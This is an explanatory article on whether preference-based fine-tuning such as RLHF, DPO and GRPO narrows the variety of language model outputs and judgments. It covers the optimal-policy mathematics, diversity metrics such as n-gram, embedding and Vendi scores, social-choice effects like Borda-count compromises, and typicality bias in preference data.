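# Does preference-based fine-tuning homogenize model judgment and aesthetic taste?

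## How preference training works and what homogenization means

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language or image model on judgments of which of two or more outputs is better. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Homogenization is a narrowing of what models produce, so that answers to the same request are alike, whether they come from one model asked repeatedly or from different models. Critics say that preference training causes this narrowing and that the result is bland.

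The prompt "Write a metaphor about time" has many good answers. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) gave a nearly identical prompt to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all three defaulted to comparing time to a river.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a large body of text. Given the metaphor prompt, it may well produce a metaphor, but it may also continue with "Write a simile about the sea", because lines like that tend to appear in lists of classroom exercises. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every candidate token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Because the draw is random, the same prompt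 gives different answers on different tries, and within-model diversity is how much those answers differ.

Everything after this point is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and the resulting set covered about 13,000 prompts. For the metaphor prompt, a contractor might write "Time is a river", and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. The model now answers the request instead of extending the worksheet. It has also learned a little of the contractor's idea of what a metaphor about time looks like, although nobody has yet compared one metaphor with another.

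For InstructGPT, contractors next ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. One contractor might rank "time is a river" above "time is a thief", while another might prefer the reverse. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward *r*. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, connects rewards to choices as follows:

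$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater prefers A, a gap of 1 to 73%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. If raters split 60 to 40 for the river over the thief, a well-fitted reward model scores the river about 0.4 higher. That difference is the same for every reader, even though it comes from a mild preference in a group of raters.

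In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A model that chased reward alone would eventually find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained model} \,\|\, \text{reference model})$$

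The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, here the SFT model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop over-optimization of the reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say it is also meant to preserve variety and keep the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. So the people who built these methods were concerned about homogenization from early on.

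Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to do without the separate reward model. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact formula, and direct preference optimization (DPO) exploits it to train on the pairs themselves. For a pair in which raters preferred A to B, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

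where π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's probability, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the river as A and the thief as B, each update pushes the river's probability up relative to the thief's, and pushes harder when the model currently has the two in the wrong order.

Some reinforcement learning involves no preferences. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, replaced the reward model with a checking function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For example, a model asked how many divisors 196 has earns a reward only if it answers nine. The metaphor prompt has no such check, because a program can confirm that a metaphor is exactly ten words long but not that it is good. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers chose checkable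 rewards over RLHF because every prompt in their data had an unambiguous test, which let them avoid the noise of a learned reward model. Data of that kind would not include a request for a metaphor.

Other developers keep such requests and have a model judge the answers. The fully documented case is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek R1, another developer's model, wrote the example answers to chat prompts for the version that reasons before it replies. For the DPO stage, the team took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model, assuming that the large one writes better. In the reinforcement learning stage, programs checked mathematics, code and explicit constraints, while a Qwen model scored open-ended chat from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. General chat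 made up about a fifth of the prompts in that stage. The team also dropped the KL penalty.

No person chooses between two metaphors at any point in that sequence. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, any taste in metaphors comes from other models, at least one step removed from what people once preferred, although the charge of homogenization is usually made against human raters and their tastes. The name of a training stage is also a poor guide to its content, since reinforcement learning called "verifiable" may include a model judge's ratings of prose.

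### Four claims in one complaint

*Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, attributes a severe loss of variety in model outputs to RLHF and related methods, and collects popular names for the problem ("AI slop", "ChatGPTese", "the Midjourney look"). Mode collapse here means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers when many would do. The page suggests that developers tolerate this because post-training improves and polishes the default answer, while the loss of variety shows only across a large body of outputs. For example, someone who asks for one metaphor may get a decent one about a river, and only a reader who sees many responses, such as a teacher marking a hundred of them, would notice the repetition.

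Four separate claims are in there:

- One model repeats itself, so its within-model diversity is low.
- Different models resemble each other, so between-model similarity is high.
- Models agree too much when they judge quality.
- What the models converge on is bland.

Any of these can occur without the others. If one assistant always writes that time is a river and another always writes that time is a thief, each repeats itself, but they don't resemble each other. If five assistants each draw evenly from the same fifty metaphors, none is repetitive, but a reader gets no more variety by switching between them.

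Judgment needs to be considered separately from writing, because a model that writes only river metaphors might still pick a fresher one when shown both. Deciding whether models agree too much also requires a standard of comparison. Five model judges that all reject the half-eaten sandwich may be right to reject it. Their agreement is more worrying if competent readers disagree with each other, or if few readers share the models' ranking. The 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors gives a rough idea of how often people agree on such comparisons, but it averages over many kinds of task, and the rate for metaphors could be quite different.

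Blandness is the hardest of the four to define. Models might all settle on the same strange and excellent metaphor without being bland, and a model could be bland while producing a hundred different clichés. The claim that models are bland is about taste, meaning a consistent pattern of preference among works that are all competent, so counting distinct answers can't settle it.

None of this shows what causes the narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that earlier researchers attributed it to different stages, including DPO for stories and SFT for reasoning. Branwen's page suggests a possible cause outside the pipeline, which is that so much ChatGPT text now circulates that models with no RLHF of their own learn to imitate it.

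### How researchers measure variety

To test the claims about repetition and resemblance, researchers collect many answers and compute how much they differ. The simplest method counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* words. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines n-gram diversity as the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total. For example, "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word runs, four of them distinct, for a score of 0.67. "Time is a river" and "hours flow like water" contain six runs, all distinct, for a score of 1. The second pair scores higher even though its two sentences express the same idea, while those in the first pair express different ones. Researchers often correct the count for length, but that doesn't fix this flaw. The flaw also shows up in practice. Karouzos and colleagues observed models whose wording stayed varied, or became more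 varied, while their meaning narrowed.

Embedding distance is meant to measure difference in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get lists that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. The river and flowing water sentences might be 0.1 apart, and the river and thief sentences 0.4 (invented but realistic figures). Because all these sentences are about time, they are fairly close together even without any homogenization.

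*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with human ratings. Three annotators rated each of 90 pairs of answers separately for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, while matching the two answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. For form, where lists, headings and length mattered a lot to the annotators, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance. One pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 got 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

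Embeddings matched human judgments better in a study by Jain and colleagues. Their annotators marked 105 pairs of answers as meaningfully different or not, and embedding distance correlated with the majority verdict at 0.78, against 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. Three model judges that were told what counts as a difference for each type of task did best, at 0.90 to 0.94. The gap between the two studies is probably partly because a yes-or-no question is easier than a five-point scale, and because the pairs ranged from trivia to riddles and some were written under instructions to differ. For creative writing, where the annotators agreed least, the judges' lead was much less clear, with embeddings at 0.79 and the judges between 0.67 and 0.87.

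Comparing models with each other calls for a baseline, and Qiu and colleagues supply one. They measure the average distance between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between answers picked at random across all prompts. Their score is

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose one assistant's metaphors lie 0.1 apart on average, two assistants' metaphors 0.2 apart, and random answers 0.9 apart. Then *N* is (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.88. A score of 1 would mean that switching assistants brings no more variety than asking the same one again. The ratio also rises when each model becomes less repetitive but the distance between models stays the same, so the raw distances need to be reported with it, as they are in the study.

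The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng adapted from ecology, answers a more intuitive question: how many really distinct answers does a set contain? Put the similarity of every pair of answers in a table, *n* rows by *n* columns, and divide every entry by *n*. The table's eigenvalues λ sum to 1, and each gives the share of the set that one independent direction of variation accounts for. The score is

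$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

A set of four identical metaphors scores 1, and a set of four wholly unrelated ones scores 4. If metaphors of the same kind count as identical and those of different kinds as unrelated, two river metaphors and two thief metaphors score 2, while three river metaphors and one thief metaphor score 1.75. The score is easy to interpret, and *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) places it in a family of measures, most of which give an effective number of distinct items.

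The Vendi Score inherits the faults of its similarity function, which is usually based on an embedding, and gives little weight to rare answers. A set of 99 "river" answers and one "thief" answer scores 1.06, though a user might care a good deal about the thief. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score (2023)* introduces variants with adjustable sensitivity to rare items. The most sensitive setting it suggests for measuring diversity gives the same hundred answers a score of about 1.7.

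Measuring logical contradiction can reveal disagreements that embeddings tend to miss. "Time heals every wound" and "time heals no wound" share a subject and nearly all their words, but they contradict each other. A classifier for natural language inference labels a pair of texts as contradictory, neutral or such that one follows from the other, and researchers average the labels over many pairs. The measure suits contested questions better than metaphors, because different metaphors don't usually contradict each other. However, it can't distinguish a range of coherent views from incoherence. Karouzos and colleagues found a model whose answers on value-laden topics still contradicted each other after training, but they could not determine which of the two explained the contradictions.

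Random text scores very well on all these measures. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only answers that pass a quality test. In its simplest form, their effective semantic diversity is the number of distinct valid answers divided by the number of answers drawn. For example, suppose a base model asked for a metaphor gives ten different answers, of which three are good metaphors and seven turn into worksheets. It scores 0.3. An assistant that gives ten good metaphors built on four ideas scores 0.4. Without the quality test, the base model would score 1.0 and the assistant would still score 0.4.

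That measure fairly describes what a user gets from ten tries, but it combines two changes that someone investigating homogenization would want to measure separately, an increase in good answers and a loss of variety among them. Karouzos and colleagues separate them by comparing the variety among all answers with the variety among correct ones, which works only where a program can check correctness. For stories, Shypula and colleagues had to use a model to judge both quality and similarity. If model judges undervalue unusual writing, filtering for quality discards unusual stories before their variety is measured, so the result depends on whether preference-based fine-tuning has homogenized model judgment.

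### When sameness is wanted

Low variety is a fault only for some requests. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variation in model outputs, groups tasks by their aim. When the aim is factual correctness, variation is an error, as when a model names a different capital of France on each try. When the aim is safety, a model should refuse a dangerous request however the user words it. Variation is desirable in fiction and brainstorming. It is also desirable when the aim is representation, because a model that keeps defaulting to the majority group, or to one country's values, leaves out everyone else.

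Many requests fall under several of these aims at once. Dhingra gives the example of a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The model should give the same facts about drug interactions every time and always refuse to suggest a dangerous dose, but it should offer a wide range of treatments. Sometimes whether responses should vary depends on the level at which they are compared. Two programs can differ in every line but still have to return the same result. Jain and colleagues make this more exact with eight task types. For a mathematics problem, the method may vary but the answer must stay the same. For "name one Spanish-speaking country", variation among correct countries is welcome. For a metaphor, responses count as different if they change a creative element such as tone or theme, but not if they only replace "river" with a synonym.

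The measures above can't account for the two ways a model can express diverse views on a contested question. When asked repeatedly whether to lower the voting age, it can give one view in some responses and the opposite in others, or it can present both views every time. Dhingra calls the first diversity across responses and the second pluralism within a response. A model that always presents both views looks homogeneous on any measure that compares whole answers, even though each reader sees more than one side. Users of Dhingra's scheme must also first decide which questions are contested and which have an answer, which is difficult.

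### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has two easily confused meanings in this debate. In statistics and in most work on language models, a model is well calibrated if about 70% of the statements to which it assigns 70% confidence are true, and likewise for other confidence levels. Calibration to users means how closely a model's choices, or the spread of its choices, match the preferences of a specified group of users.

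Rafailov and colleagues give an example that shows the difference between the two senses. Half of all people may believe some misconception, and a good model should capture how common that belief is, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. Matching the population would be a mistake there because the question has a correct answer, whereas a choice between metaphors does not. If 60% of readers prefer the river and 40% the thief, a model that always writes the river agrees with the majority but misrepresents the readers as a group. It would match their spread by writing the river six times in ten. The two senses coincide only when a model forecasts preferences. If a judge gives the river a 60% chance of winning over a random reader, that is a probability claim about users that can be checked against their preferences.

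Ouyang and colleagues state that their method aligned InstructGPT to a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and that the contractors were not the people who wrote the prompts. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred the model over GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. But the new contractors came from the same vendors, and the work was over 96% in English. A model can match such a group's preferences closely and still suit a novelist or a reader in Lagos poorly.

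## What the mathematics predicts

A formula gives the exact best solution to the RLHF objective. If 60% of raters prefer "time is a river" to "time is a thief", a model at that solution produces the river phrase about 98% of the time at a typical penalty strength. The same formula explains how a compromise style can displace everyone's favorite, and how a mild preference for the familiar can reduce variety among equally good jokes. Real training often ends some way from this solution, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

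### The best solution to the objective

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share *p* of raters prefer A to B, a well-fitted reward model learns the gap

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a 60–40 split, the gap is log 1.5, or about 0.405. Written out over all possible answers *y*, the RLHF objective of average reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

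Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, derives the solution in a few lines. Multiply each answer's reference probability by e<sup>r/β</sup>, then divide by a constant *Z* so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward and substituting it into the objective leaves

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

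The first term is fixed. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best a model can do is to match π\*. DPO has the same optimum. For any two answers *Z* cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove this version in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. At the optimum, the model's odds equal the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by the reference model's odds.

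### From a majority to near-unanimity

If raters favor answer A 60–40, the odds for A are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, so A gets 98% of outputs if the reference model gave both answers equal probability. At β = 1 the exponent is 1, and A gets 60% under the same assumption.

| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
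|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this result for two answers and put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. They argue that it affects even trivial choices, so that if people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the trained model will still pick one of them nearly every time. The table suggests that this is right at the low end of the range, but at β = 0.1 a 51–49 preference moves the split only to 60–40. An exact tie leaves the reference model's split unchanged.

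Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, even though a stronger penalty preserves more variety, because a single setting, β, controls two effects. The negative of the KL divergence is the entropy of the model's outputs (how spread out they are) plus a term that rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. A developer who raises β to keep the spread therefore also ties the model more closely to the reference. If 95% of raters prefer a proper metaphor to a worksheet continuation, and the reference model gives the two equal probability, then at β = 1 the trained model still writes the worksheet one time in twenty. At β = 0.1 it practically never writes the worksheet, but it also rarely writes the thief metaphor. Because of this trade-off, Slocum and colleagues propose separate settings for the two terms.

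Amplifying a majority preference isn't always a fault. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, and they note that much of this disagreement may be random error. A model might give an answer 98% of the time when only 60% of raters chose it. If the other 40% chose by mistake, the model has corrected their errors, but if they sincerely preferred the other answer, it has nearly erased a minority taste. The labels and the optimum are the same in both cases.

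GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work from the same formula with weaker penalties. At β = 0.001, a value they call common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as the other. They conclude that solving the objective correctly produces collapse, even with unlimited computing power and perfect data. They count an optimum as diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that because e<sup>r/β</sup> is never zero, every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, so the penalty prevents mode collapse. Both statements are true, but only the first is useful to a reader, because an answer with a probability of one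 in a million will almost never turn up in ten tries.

### When the answers are equally good

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential terms cancel and the optimum keeps the ratio that the reference model gave them, whatever the value of β. So when every correct answer earns the same reward, the optimum is no narrower among the correct answers than the reference model was. Any imbalance among them was already in the reference model and comes from SFT or the base model's training data. GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless treat this as another route to collapse, because training with equal rewards never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

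Things get more complicated when the rarer answer is also the better one. GX-Chen and colleagues give a toy example in which a common answer earns a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one earns 1.0, with reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The two become equally likely at

$$\beta = \frac{1.0 - 0.75}{5.95 - 4.05} \approx 0.132$$

The common answer dominates when β is above that value, and the rare one dominates when β is below it. In the simulation, the dominant answer switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, can therefore increase variety at first and then destroy it.

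Researchers also disagree about which part of the mathematics explains the loss of diversity. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning minimizes a "mode-seeking" form of KL divergence, which penalizes a model for giving answers outside the target distribution but hardly at all for neglecting answers inside it. GX-Chen and colleagues reject this kind of explanation. They point out that the intuition comes from fitting a simple shape to a complicated one. A single bell curve can fit only one of two peaks well, but a language model is flexible enough to represent both. If the model ends up with one peak, the target probably had only one. They seem to be right about the optimum, although the form of divergence may still matter when training stops before reaching it.

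### The compromise that nobody loves

With more than two answers, the winner may not be anybody's favorite. Suppose there are three equal groups of readers, where one likes plain prose best, another ornate prose, and the third jokes. Every group ranks the same pleasant compromise second and has no consistent preference between the other two styles.

When raters compare the compromise with plain prose, the group that prefers plain prose votes against it and the other two groups vote for it, so it wins 2 to 1. It beats ornate prose and jokes by the same margin, while any two of the three styles tie. A reward model can fit these results perfectly by scoring the compromise log 2, or about 0.69, above each of the three styles. At β = 0.1, the compromise is then 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as likely as each style, so it makes up 1,024/1,027, or 99.7%, of outputs.

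Setting β to 1 doesn't fully solve the problem. The compromise still gets 40% and each style 20%, although no reader ranks the compromise first. Slocum and colleagues extend their result to many answers, but they assume that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. Under that model, a reward advantage of log 2 implies that 40% of readers like the compromise best. The assumption fails when readers fall into distinct camps.

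Whether the compromise is a bad outcome depends on how much readers value it. Suppose they value their favorite style at 10 and the other two at 0. Picking a style at random gives them 3.3 on average. Always writing the compromise is better than that if everyone values it at 6, and worse if everyone values it at 2, but raters would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result. When something the reward model can't see affects raters' choices, no number of comparisons is guaranteed to reveal which answer has the highest average value. They call the unseen factor hidden context, which here is the group each rater belongs to.

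Siththaranjan and colleagues' main theorem shows that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the reward model instead ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. They give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer to read something else, while the grant matters enormously to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant may well have positive value on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons. With two answers, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal policy leaves it out 99.9999% of the time.

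The same study includes a synthetic test that bears more directly on blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered a set of answers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer is worth its number to everybody. From 0.8 upward, it is worth twice its number half of the time and nothing the other half, so its average value is still its number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, so the divisive answers did badly. By the definition they used, a divisive answer worth 0.9 on average gets a Borda count of 0.5, the same as an uncontroversial answer worth 0.4. This is about as close as the theory comes to predicting bland writing. An answer that delights some readers and bores others gets less credit than its average value deserves, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues say the effect can also be protective, since giving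 full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The usual summary, that RLHF amplifies the majority, is strictly true only when there are two possible answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey that treats model training as a kind of voting, warns that the Borda count can pass over an option that would beat every other one head-to-head. Suppose 60% of raters rank a bold answer first, a safe one second and a weak one third, while the other 40% rank the safe one first, the weak one second and the bold one last. The bold answer beats each rival 60–40, but the safe answer has the higher Borda count, 0.7 to 0.6, because every rater prefers it to the weak one. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, the safe answer makes up about 95% of outputs. If the weak answer is removed from the data, the bold one makes up 98%. The winner therefore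 depends on which other answers the developers happened to sample, whereas in an election the list of candidates is fixed in advance. The survey notes that training also differs from an election because the set of possible outputs is vast and the model changes as the data come in.

### Familiarity as a tiebreaker

In the examples so far, raters disagreed with each other. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, show that variety can shrink even if they all agree, provided that they share a small preference for familiar text. They split the reward into the true quality of an answer and a bonus for being typical, and they measure typicality by the log-probability that the reference model gives to the text:

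$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Put this into the formula for the optimum, and the bonus merges with the reference probability:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a reference model, when asked for a joke about coffee, tells one of four equally good jokes, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Without typicality bias, the optimum keeps those probabilities. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and the optimum cubes the probabilities and rescales them to 64, 27, 8 and 1%. If the jokes have nothing in common, the Vendi score falls from 3.6 effective jokes to 2.4, even if no rater thinks the most common joke is funnier.

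A small difference in quality can outweigh the bonus, though. With β = 0.1 and γ = 3, the rarest joke becomes as likely as the most common one if its true reward is about 0.42 higher, which corresponds to a 60–40 preference for it among raters who ignore familiarity. The derivation therefore applies best to prompts with many answers of nearly equal merit, and Zhang and colleagues present the bias as a tiebreaker among such answers.

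Zhang and colleagues found evidence of the bias in preference data, with α at roughly 0.57 on one dataset. That number can't go straight into the formula, because they estimated it from log-probability averaged per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text. With β = 0.1, direct substitution gives γ = 6.7, and the most common joke makes up 87% of outputs. But if each joke is 50 tokens long, a weight of 0.57 on the average is only 0.0114 on the total. Then γ is 1.11, and the four jokes make up 42, 30, 19 and 9% of outputs, close to their original shares. At β = 0.01, the corrected γ is 2.1, and the most common joke makes up 55%. Typicality bias pushes toward sameness, but how strongly depends heavily on the penalty and the length of the text.

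### What a label on one pair leaves out

A more basic objection to preference data, which doesn't depend on any particular bias, is that comparing two texts doesn't measure variety across the whole collection. A rater who compares a river metaphor for time with a thief metaphor can say which is better, but can't say that the model has already produced ninety river metaphors that day. People may prefer the river in every comparison and still dislike a world in which all metaphors for time are rivers.

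The objective's reward term also takes no account of variety. It multiplies each answer's reward by its probability and adds the results, so similarity between answers does not lower the total. If the river answer scores slightly higher than the thief answer, ten river answers score higher than five of each. Only the penalty depends on the overall spread of outputs, and it pulls that spread toward the reference model's, whether or not readers would like it.

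Developers could ask raters to compare whole sets, but the number of possible sets grows quickly with set size. Fifty metaphors form 1,225 pairs and more than ten billion sets of ten. A reward model could learn from a small sample of those sets, so this is possible in principle but expensive. Ordinary labels may also carry a little of the missing information. A rater who has read forty river metaphors in one morning might start choosing the thief metaphor out of boredom. But the reward model's input doesn't include what the rater read earlier, so the boredom becomes another hidden context, and the model averages its effect into a single score.

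### How closely real training follows the formula

Trained models can fall far short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues took comparisons that several raters had judged and checked how often a trained model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Zephyr-7B, which was trained with DPO, did so for 54% of pairs after a correction for length, whereas perfect optimization would have given about 98%. Across the models they tested, the shortfall ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points. They also found that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the reference model ranked wrongly. If preference training changes probabilities this little, majority amplification is probably much weaker than the table above implies, and more of the reference model's variety (or lack of it) survives.

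They also point out that most preference datasets have only one rater per pair or report only the overall verdict. A single vote looks the same as unanimity, and the formula gives infinite odds when raters are unanimous. A model can learn that a preference is really 60–40 only by generalizing from similar pairs.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a reward model and counted the distinct kinds of answers it gave to creative prompts. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterward, depending on the algorithm. These differences are well within the margin of error. Variety of meaning, measured by embeddings, fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety of wording rose. This modest narrowing is far smaller than the near-total collapse their formula predicts for weak penalties.

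Another of their experiments went wrong in the opposite direction. They rewarded a language model equally for answering "1" or "2" and gave it nothing for any other output. The optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between the two numbers, but across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the runs with the standard penalty collapsed onto a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favored. That initial bias could explain part of the result, but nothing in the formula would lead any run to end on 2.

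Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. A model learns only from answers it produces, so common answers get more reinforcement. In their idealized setting, the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

$$p_A\, a_A - p_B\, a_B$$

where *p* is an answer's current probability and *a* is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model tells one good joke 40% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time, and duds the remaining 40%. With rewards of 1 for the good jokes and 0 for the duds, the average is 0.6 and both good jokes are 0.4 above it. The common joke gets a push of 0.16 and the rare one 0.08, so the gap widens although the jokes are equally good. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable. That seems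 too strong for ordinary RLHF. The pushes shrink as the duds disappear, and their equation covers only the reward term, whereas a penalty pulls the ratio back toward its starting value. But it does show how a model can lose variety that the best solution would have kept.

The penalty varies a good deal. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training to hold the model at a chosen distance from the reference. Later developers mostly used a small fixed value, and several recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty. Without it, a model maximizes reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. If several answers tie for the highest score, any split among them earns the same reward, so the course of training determines which ones survive. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends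 to find solutions close to the starting model even without a constraint, which may reduce this concentration.

Some algorithms have a different optimum, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models. GRPO scores each answer against a group of answers to the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the result doesn't follow the exponential formula. In a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so a reward gap that reflects a 51–49 preference counts as much as one that reflects 99–1. With large groups and only two possible answers, the outcome again depends on β but not on the size of the gap. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, their analysis implies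 that the trained model gives the better one about 99.96% of the time at β = 0.04, the default in a popular training library. On this account, GRPO amplifies slight preferences even more than standard RLHF does.

Errors in the reward model can also narrow a model's outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes over-optimization, in which a model learns so much from one reward that it gets worse at other things. The formula magnifies errors just as it magnifies preferences. Suppose four jokes are equally good and have equal reference probabilities, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.3. At β = 0.1, that joke becomes 20 times as likely as each of the others and makes up 87% of outputs, although no rater preferred it.

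The source of the narrowing affects whether models come to resemble each other. Accidental errors that differ between companies' reward models don't make the companies' models converge. But two companies' models drift toward the same answers if both companies' raters favor familiar text, or if both models start from similar reference models. The formula describes one model answering one prompt, so it doesn't show which of these situations holds.

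The mathematics also doesn't imply that judgment narrows along with writing. β applies only when a model learns to write. A reward model that has learned a 60–40 preference still gives the thief a 40% chance of being a random rater's choice, even as the model trained against it almost stops producing the thief. At the optimum, the original preference can even be recovered from the writing model. The log of the factor by which training shifted the odds between the two answers, multiplied by β, equals 0.405, the log-odds of the raters' 60–40 split. Averaging over groups can still distort a judge's ranking, as the Borda examples show.

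## What raters and preference datasets reward

Preference training passes raters' choices on to the model, but raters can choose only among the answers that developers show them. Studies of preference data suggest that raters tend to prefer predictable text, though this may partly reflect a sensible dislike of awkward writing. There is better evidence that the answers are often too similar for raters to express many of their preferences.

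### A lean toward predictable text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily read text as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues, who derived how typicality bias affects a trained model, looked for the same tendency in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. HelpSteer contains 35,331 model-written answers, mostly four or fewer per prompt, according to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026). Each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness, so a researcher can take two answers rated equally correct and compare their helpfulness ratings.

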